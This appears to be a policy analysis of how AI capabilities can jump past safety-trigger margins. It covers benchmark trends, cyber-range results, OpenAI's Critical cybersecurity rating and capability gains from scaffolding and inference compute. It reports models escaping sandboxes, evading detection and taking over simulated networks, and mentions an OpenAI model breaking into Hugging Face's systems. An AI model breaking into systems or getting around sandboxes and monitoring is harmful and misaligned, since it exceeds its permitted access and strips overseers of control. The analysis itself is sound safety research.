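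The benchmark it replaced, SWE-bench Verified, shows how misleading a single result can be. OpenAI had found faults in at least 16% of its problems, many of which rejected correct answers. A model should therefore have needed luck or memorised answers to score much above 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement. Testing it on problems written after its training ended would settle the question, because it could not have memorised the answers.

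The two indices also compare the model with different things. Anthropic's line contains only its own models, and Todd observes that the company had been behind the field on Epoch's index and may partly have been catching up. One or two months is the better figure for judging progress across the industry, but five to seven months is better for judging whether Anthropic's own margin was wide enough, because its trigger depends on its own models. A developer that is catching up can at least use its rivals' models to gauge what its next one may be able to do.

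The remaining possibility is a lasting change of pace. Several models in a row above the old trend line would establish that, especially if they came in different sizes, but one model can't. More evidence for it had appeared by November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

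That period includes Mythos Preview, so the jump from that model accounts for some of the faster pace. On the scale in the Opus 4.7 system card, a year at double the old pace would add 13.6 extra points. Mythos Preview's lead accounts for 5.8 of them, so more than half must have come from other gains. At the bottom of METR's interval, though, the extra gain would be only about 4 points, which Mythos Preview alone could explain. Most likely, a larger model produced much of the jump in April and the underlying pace also rose.

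### Whether progress is smooth overall

Greenblatt had thought that 2025 might bring a sudden leap, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training several models much larger than GPT-4. Instead, he found somewhat faster progress without "any very large jumps". This is probably the best evidence that progress is smooth, because there were good reasons to expect a large jump that year.

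METR's original study also found that an exponential fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Todd reports that many people nevertheless expect faster-than-exponential growth. They reason that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should soon manage several months. One reader objected that junior programmers who become good at projects lasting weeks don't automatically become good at guiding a large project for years. Even on the fastest estimates, METR's data have not yet settled this, because METR has few tasks at the lengths where the two views differ.

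Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether "progress" means the industry's or a single company's. The industry trend combines many companies' releases, so one company's leap fills a gap that a rival's model would soon have filled. Each company's own progress still comes in steps. Mythos Preview, for example, was close to the industry's trend but far above Anthropic's.

A jump uses up part of a margin once, whereas faster progress shortens the warning time that every later margin provides. The acceleration around 2024 roughly halved that warning time, though it involved no dramatic single model. A developer that looked only for dramatic releases would have missed this acceleration, even though it shortened warning time more than the jumps did.

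### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on harder and less clear-cut tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Task length is one difficulty in measuring these jumps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Few experts can spend weeks on a test task, so as tasks get longer, the scale depends more on estimates of human time and less on measurements.

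Models are also weak at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check such work, so it is slow to grade and harder to train on. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, so a model's time horizon can grow much faster than its usefulness to a researcher.

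Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as a week of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the extrapolations convert index scores into horizons well beyond the range METR had tested.

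An inflated horizon is mostly a safe error for a trigger, because a trigger based on tidy tasks fires early if the model is better at those than at real ones. But this depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer network has a clear test of success, so a benchmark may resemble the real task fairly closely. Research judgement has no such test, so a developer could miss a jump in it altogether.

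### Which margins would have survived

Suppose Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 and found it just below a trigger. The next leading model, Mythos Preview, was seven to nine months of ordinary progress ahead of it. The table compares that jump with margins in effective compute, which grows ninefold in a normal year, and in time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. The comparison assumes that a month of progress on the index equals a month on either of the other scales.

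| Margin | Normal time to cross it | Left after a 7-month jump | Left after a 9-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold effective compute | 3.8 months | None | None |
| 4-fold effective compute | 7.6 months | 0.6 months | None |
| 6-fold effective compute | 9.8 months | 2.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 4-fold time horizon | 7.2 months | 0.2 months | None |
| 16-fold time horizon | 14.4 months | 7.4 months | 5.4 months |

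The jump amounts to 3.6-fold to 5.2-fold growth in effective compute. Anthropic's original sixfold margin would have been large enough, though only just at the higher estimate. A fourfold margin would have been large enough only at the lower estimate, and a twofold margin would have been too small at either.

If the developer still has to prepare, the margin must cover the jump and leave time for that work. The developer in the worked example needed one month to test and decide and six months to build its safeguards. After a seven-month jump, only the sixteenfold time-horizon margin leaves enough time, with less than two weeks to spare. After a nine-month jump, even that margin falls short by 1.6 months. With any of the smaller margins, the developer would have to halt or have its safeguards ready beforehand.

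Measurement error makes this worse. If METR's mix of tasks understated a model's horizon by a factor of two, a model that appeared to be just below the trigger would already have used up 3.6 months of its margin. The sixteenfold margin would then have 3.8 months left after the smaller jump and 1.8 months after the larger one. If ordinary progress also doubled in speed, a jump of the same size in effective compute would leave the same multiple remaining, but the next models would cross it in half the time. That would leave 0.4 to 1.4 months of the sixfold margin.

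These figures are for average ability across many benchmarks, and a single dangerous skill can jump further. Epoch AI, for example, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on an index of cybersecurity tests alone. The figures also can't be applied to Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which doesn't give a margin to compare them with.

Unlike an outside forecaster, a developer knows how large its next training run will be. If larger runs cause much of the jump, the developer can widen the margin before starting an unusually large one, or test the model several times during training. If a run brings nine months' worth of ordinary progress, three evenly spaced tests during it would limit the progress between tests to about 2.3 months' worth.

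## Uneven progress and sudden gains in single skills

The time horizon and the capabilities index both average over many tasks, so they can rise steadily while one dangerous skill goes from nearly useless to reliable between two releases. Developers set their thresholds for particular skills, so a model could cross one suddenly even if both averages rise smoothly.

### How small gains multiply in a long task

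Suppose a task has n steps, a model completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is

p^n

A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable at each step completes it about 82% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
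|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A model can raise its reliability on a step from 90% to 99% by learning to check its own work, even if its first attempts get no better. If it fails 10% of the time but always notices and gets one fresh attempt, it will fail both attempts only 1% of the time.

Still, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% means cutting errors tenfold. The length of task that the model completes half the time then grows from about 7 steps to about 69. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace for time horizons, this growth takes about a year. Compounding alone therefore produces a steep increase that regular tests could detect partway.

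A model can make a real jump in capability by gaining one missing skill. Suppose a task requires 20 steps, and a model is 99% reliable at 19 of them but only 1% reliable at the other. It completes fewer than 1% of its attempts, and further practice at the 19 steps hardly helps. If the next model is 95% reliable at the weak step, it completes 78% of its attempts, although average reliability per step has risen only from 94% to 99%.

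In METR's tests of GPT-5, the model either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its time horizon. The average success rate over many such tasks rises smoothly as models improve, even if performance on each task switches abruptly from failure to success.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply.

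Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score follows the p^n curve, and steady gains on each digit look like a leap. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, one of which required an exact match.

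Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement, so the two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. The reply is convincing for arithmetic, but not for every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This happened even with metrics that gave credit for gradual improvement.

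Whether anyone can predict the score on a particular task beforehand matters more for a safety trigger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict such scores from the prediction error of smaller models. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

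Long tasks add another difficulty because their steps aren't independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues confirmed that small gains per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. But they found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Someone extrapolating from model size alone would have missed that improvement.

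### When the harm needs the whole task

Testers can give partial credit, but an attacker who needs control of a network gets little from completing 31 of the 32 required steps. For harms like this, the all-or-nothing metric measures the danger itself, and the success rate on the whole task can rise steeply no matter how testers score the individual steps.

Partial credit is still useful as a warning because it rises earlier than the rate of complete success. But it is hard to convert into a chance of complete success. If a tester knows only that a model is between 93% and 97% reliable per step, the model's chance of completing 20 steps could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The conversion also fails if the model lacks a necessary skill, since a good average doesn't make up for it.

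An attacker may not need a reliable model. A model that succeeds 12% of the time has about a 72% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, the model becomes dangerous well before it succeeds most of the time. On a well-monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders, and the attacker would get far fewer tries.

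### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, the model attacks a small, weakly defended company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

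The newer model looks about 40% better than Opus 4.6 when partial credit is counted, but it completed three takeovers in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 completed none in ten. Compounding may not explain the whole difference. If every step had been equally hard and each attempt had ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply that it completed about one attempt in five. The chance of it completing none of its ten attempts would then be about 9%, so the result is weak evidence that a few hard steps were blocking it.

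A second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control physical equipment (operational technology), has a clearer example of a blocked task. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the AI Security Institute cautioned that the result did not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking operational technology. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

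The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

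The institute published these results on December 1, 2026, less than eight months after it reported the first success on the weakly defended network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain too hard for models for much longer. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build the range, so models can catch up with a test designed to be beyond them by the time it is ready.

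The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen earlier models do on its ranges. This suggests that Sol lacked something the attack required, though it doesn't rule out a large but ordinary gain in reliability.

Three test conditions limit what these results show about real networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what a public user could do. This is the right way to test for a capability threshold, because safeguards offer no protection once someone gets around them or steals the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head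 start. Both made the attack easier. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same extra access.

The missing defenders probably matter most. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra short challenges in separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

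These challenges show how modest gains can compound, although they are not steps of Zero Energy. A chain of 20 tasks would succeed about 4% of the time if each task had an 85% chance of success, and always if each had a 100% chance. If an attack also had to escape notice five times, with a 52% chance each time, it would succeed less than 4% of the time even if every other step worked. Evasion may therefore be the weak step in attacks on well-defended networks, and a large gain in evasion could make those attacks practical quite suddenly.

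### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra to be dangerous at hacking three months before the institute published its results. Under the OpenAI framework of April 2025, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

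Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High, and suitable security while it develops the model. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That rating gave about six months' notice before the company announced its suspicion about Astra on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

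The evidence included attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts gave the model a goal, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas about how to proceed. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

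Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its sandboxed tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed it, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's framework also leaves room for judgement, since it doesn't define how many systems count as "many". The institute's result supports the rating, especially on the second condition, because the models broke into a hardened network by routes that nobody had planted. That independent support came after OpenAI had released both models.

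In August, OpenAI paused Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements but continued some training and testing under stricter controls. It had also paused certain training for two weeks after a separate incident in which another OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, four days before making the rating.

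Whether this met the promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect only with the rating, OpenAI could argue that its new standards were already in place. If a serious suspicion was enough, the work that continued in August was allowed only if OpenAI had already specified standards good enough for a Critical model. By August 18, OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them, which supports its case if those requirements were strict enough. A commitment meant for sudden gains should state whether a serious suspicion or the rating starts the halt, because the model may be least protected in the weeks between them.

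### Setting thresholds for each domain

GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests from the system card and from Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping restricted software environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
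| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The last two rows come from the four tests that OpenAI uses to look for Critical ability in biological design. On a third test, predicting how mutations change a protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Astra was below OpenAI's provisional Critical level on all four. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had "mixed changes" in biology and no distinct step up, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

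A single score for general ability would obscure these differences. In an average of 40 equally weighted tests, a 60-point gain on one test adds only 1.5 points. Mythos Preview, for example, was much further ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index than on its general index. A developer who waited for an unusual rise in the general index before running specialised tests could easily miss such a gain.

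Separate thresholds for each domain are therefore the right design, and they also mean a developer doesn't have to apply the strictest rules everywhere when only one skill has jumped. But a margin wide enough in biology may be far too narrow in cybersecurity, so each domain needs its own margin, based on how quickly skills in that domain have been improving.

The domains also depend on each other. OpenAI warned in its framework that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity may therefore weaken OpenAI's biological safeguards, even if its biological skills haven't changed. OpenAI should recheck those safeguards whenever a model crosses the cybersecurity threshold.

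An intermediate level gives warning only if some model reaches it without also reaching the danger level. Suppose a developer starts preparing when a model succeeds at a 20-step attack 20% of the time, and treats 80% as the danger level. Those success rates require about 92% and 99% reliability per step, so a release that raises per-step reliability from 90% to just over 99% passes both levels at once. OpenAI's models did reach High before Critical, but on Zero Energy the institute recorded no partial success rate between Sol's failures and the Astra models' success on every attempt. A trigger set at occasional success there would have given no warning between those models.

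Testing only the complete attack makes such a surprise more likely. A developer can also start a model past the step that usually blocks it and see how much of the rest it can do. In April, for example, the Cooling Tower testers could have given Mythos Preview access past the office systems to learn whether it could already attack the operational technology. If a model can do every step but one, the developer should treat the margin as nearly used up, even if the model has never completed the attack.

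## Capability gains after a model has been tested

A developer tests a model over a few weeks, with particular software and a limited budget, but people may use the model for years. In that time they can write better prompts and scaffolding, connect the model to new tools, give it more inference compute, fine-tune it, or have many copies work together. Any of these can make the model more capable without another large training run, so a rule based on training compute would not require a new test.

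### Who can improve a model and who would notice

The developer can use all of these routes and should know when it does. Customers can use most of them, and someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can use them all.

| Route | Customer | Someone with the weights | What the developer might notice about a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffolding | Yes | Yes | The requests, but not how well the customer's software works |
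| New tools | Yes | Yes | The model's messages to and from the tool |
| More inference compute | Yes, up to a spending limit | Yes, with enough chips | Unusually heavy use |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | The training data |
| Many copies | Yes, up to a usage limit | Yes, with enough chips | Many related requests at once |

The last column is about customers because their requests pass through the developer's servers. When someone runs the weights on other computers, those servers have no record of it.

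Even when customers use a model heavily, its developer may not learn that it has become more capable. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for a small, cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Such a system could catch a request for weapon instructions, but it would have more trouble with scaffolding that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Tools can also add abilities that no conversation reveals. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) mentions a model connected to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals.

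Customers can now have a stronger model write good scaffolding for them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave strong models 195 sample questions about what characters in a situation believe or want. Each strong model then wrote scaffolding to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer 3,900 new questions. The best scaffolding raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91% without changing its weights, and every strong model produced some gain.

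Much of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code. On one of the four benchmarks, the strong models found rules that were mostly enough to answer the questions, which is closer to a shortcut than to better reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a weak model could gain as much at hacking or biology. But it means releasing a strong model can make older models more capable, including some their developers tested long ago and no longer think about.

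### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements of such different kinds, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then enhances it, for example by giving it a web browser. If a model without the browser would need training compute C′ to do equally well, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

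One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Many of the estimates are minimums like this one, because the original experiments included no larger model that matched the enhanced one.

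Davidson and his colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results, some of which appear below.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
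| Agent scaffolding | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

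"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it studied improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

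A single enhancement that raises effective compute fivefold exceeds the fourfold growth that Anthropic's first policy allowed between tests. It also uses up most of the policy's sixfold margin, leaving a factor of 1.2 (6 / 5), which ordinary progress, at ninefold growth a year, would use up in a month. Two enhancements of 2.5 times each would exceed the margin if their gains multiplied, though Davidson and his colleagues could not say how well enhancements combine.

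These estimates are out of date and don't carry over directly to a 2026 model, because leading models already reason step by step and use tools, and a competent test includes those gains. Only gains that the test left out can use up the margin later. Most of the gains were specific to one subject, but a narrow gain is enough to cross that subject's threshold.

More recent studies tend to report the change in score, which doesn't require knowing how much compute went into each model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecast in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% with a lot. A developer relying on the lower figure would have underestimated the share of problems the model could solve by nearly half.

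### ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has produced some of the largest recent differences. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at games that looked much harder. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the low score to the software running the test. After each move, the software threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history became too long.

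OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them. Without any change to the model itself, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote only about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize now reports results for two setups, a standard one that is the same for every model and an adapter that lets a model use its developer's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best standard result. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

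In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal adds in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only with the adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

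On the standard setup, the new model was less than 8 points better than GPT-6 Astra, while the adapter had improved GPT-6 Astra by 37 points. A developer that ran tests only when it had a new model would have missed the larger gain.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup, since giving every model the same interface makes comparisons between developers fairer. A safety test, however, should use whatever setup gets the most out of the model, because an attacker will try to do the same. OpenAI was already using both settings in its products, so from the start ARC Prize's test used a less capable setup than customers had.

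Outsiders can find such improvements too. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running models, scored 99.95% with Anthropic's Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. The two scores may cover different games, and Sol's results suggest that the public games are easier, but that would hardly explain a gap of almost 70 points. Faisal reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 in the ARC Prize competition scored 72.56%, and that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. Their users could improve them further without any AI company noticing.

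The games don't measure a dangerous ability. They have fixed rules and reward remembering earlier moves, so the same settings might improve scores much less on a test of biological knowledge. The settings would probably matter more in a long attack on a computer network, where a model has to remember what it has already tried.

### How much inference compute adds

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how larger token budgets affect models' performance in subjects closer to the thresholds. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, allowing 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as the tests usually do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit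 from 64,000 tokens to 5 million.

Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several subjects, including cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate each generation's capabilities by more than the last. This is a problem for capability triggers because the error grows as models approach the threshold.

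The benefit also depended on how a model could use the budget. Repeated attempts at an answer helped on every benchmark, and telling the model whether each attempt was correct helped a lot on some. A hacker often gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or doesn't, while someone growing a pathogen may wait days to learn whether a step succeeded. Tests of hacking should therefore let the model check its attempts, as the institute's did.

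Splitting the budget among separate attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks that require the model to build on its earlier actions. Many copies working independently may therefore add little to a long network attack unless they can share information. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could direct up to 64 helpers, which may be more dangerous than having copies work independently.

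McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that would work on any benchmark, so their results are a lower bound. An attacker who spends months on scaffolding for one task should do better.

### Ord's argument about thresholds

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks these gains change what thresholds can govern. Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. But users can make up for less training with more inference compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

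Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times as much inference compute on a task helps as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth a factor r in training, a user who wants a compute-equivalent gain of G needs to multiply inference compute by

10^(log G / log r)

For G = 6, this is 6 if r = 10 and about 43 if r = 3. Even at the lower rate, a user could cross a sixfold margin by spending about 43 times as much on each task, which is well within the range the institute tested. The formula holds only until performance levels off, which Ord says often happens after inference compute has grown a few hundredfold or thousandfold. He adds that developers keep finding ways to postpone that point.

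This is a strong argument against relying on training compute alone. *Beyond Training* finds a growing consensus that training compute is still useful for choosing which models to examine, and Ord agrees that regulators need not abandon it. The argument is weaker against capability thresholds. Ord suggests that regulators might rely on them more, provided that testers assume large inference budgets. A developer can usually spend more on a test than an attacker can on an attack, so it can find out in advance what most attackers could achieve.

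It is hard to decide how much to spend on a test. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A plateau is more reassuring, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of turns, or poor memory management, can also cause one.

Another reply to Ord is that few people can afford very expensive runs. He accepts this for uses that require running a model at large scale. If each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and stealing the weights saves a thief little money. But he argues that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon, might be able to pay for an enormous amount of compute once.

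The exception covers much of what capability thresholds are meant to address. Even if a working attack on a browser is expensive to find, copying it costs almost nothing. Ord also describes how a developer could make an expensive ability cheaper to use, by running a model with a large inference budget and then training another model to give the same answers without it. Others could do this too if they collected enough of the answers. In the 2023 estimates, fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations was worth a factor of about 10.

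High prices also give less protection over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares two users whose models had the same effective training compute. The first keeps increasing its spending on inference, while the second benefits only from better chips and more efficient models. The second user falls behind, but its token budget still grows exponentially. It can therefore still reach a fixed danger level, and the timing matters more than the gap between the two users.

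The cost reply is most useful when a threshold defines the attacker. Karnofsky's example was a person with about $50,000 and six months. A tester can work out how much inference $50,000 would buy, check the model's score with that much inference, and repeat the calculation as prices fall. If the threshold doesn't include a budget, two testers might reach opposite conclusions about a model's safety from the same results.

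### What developers can do

The most direct remedy is strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get a model's best performance during the test. Testers can use the best available scaffolding, fine-tune the model for the task, and allow many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of inference budgets, so readers can see whether performance was still improving. Given the experiment by Qian and colleagues, it would also make sense for testers to have the strongest available model write scaffolding, since customers can do the same.

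Elicitation can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, so the developer also needs an allowance for later gains. Davidson and colleagues suggested using a safety margin for this purpose. If later enhancements are worth a factor e, they reduce a margin of m to m / e, and

warning time = T × log₂(m / e)

In the first worked example, a fourfold margin between the trigger level and the danger level gave 14 months of warning. An enhancement worth a factor of 5 would immediately push a model at the trigger level past the danger level. To keep the 14 months of warning, the developer would need a 20-fold margin.

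The allowance e is hard to choose because the 2023 estimates range from no gain to several thousandfold. A developer could get a better figure for each domain by retesting its older models with current scaffolding and measuring how much they have improved since release. Past gains can still be a poor guide if someone finds an unusually good method, and a very large allowance would cause false alarms.

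If a developer retests models that are already in use, it can make a smaller allowance, because the allowance has to cover only the gains between tests. Retesting on fixed dates is not enough, since an important enhancement can appear the day after a test. A developer should also retest when it adds a tool, offers fine-tuning or raises a spending limit, and when a much stronger model that can write scaffolding comes out. If an old model turns out to exceed a threshold, its developer can add safeguards or stop offering it.

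Limiting access can prevent some of these gains. A developer might reserve fine-tuning, very large inference budgets and the ability to run many copies at once for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's 2024 plans included checking whether partners were trustworthy and what they intended to do before relaxing safeguards for them. However, many legitimate customers want the same features, and a determined user can divide the work among several accounts. Limits also do little to prevent gains from better prompts and scaffolding, which any customer can write.

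Retesting and access limits both depend on the developer controlling the weights. If a new test shows that a model is dangerous after its weights are published, the developer can't delete other people's copies, install safeguards on their computers or stop them from fine-tuning. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the original. The test result could still help defenders prepare, for example by fixing software that the model can now attack.

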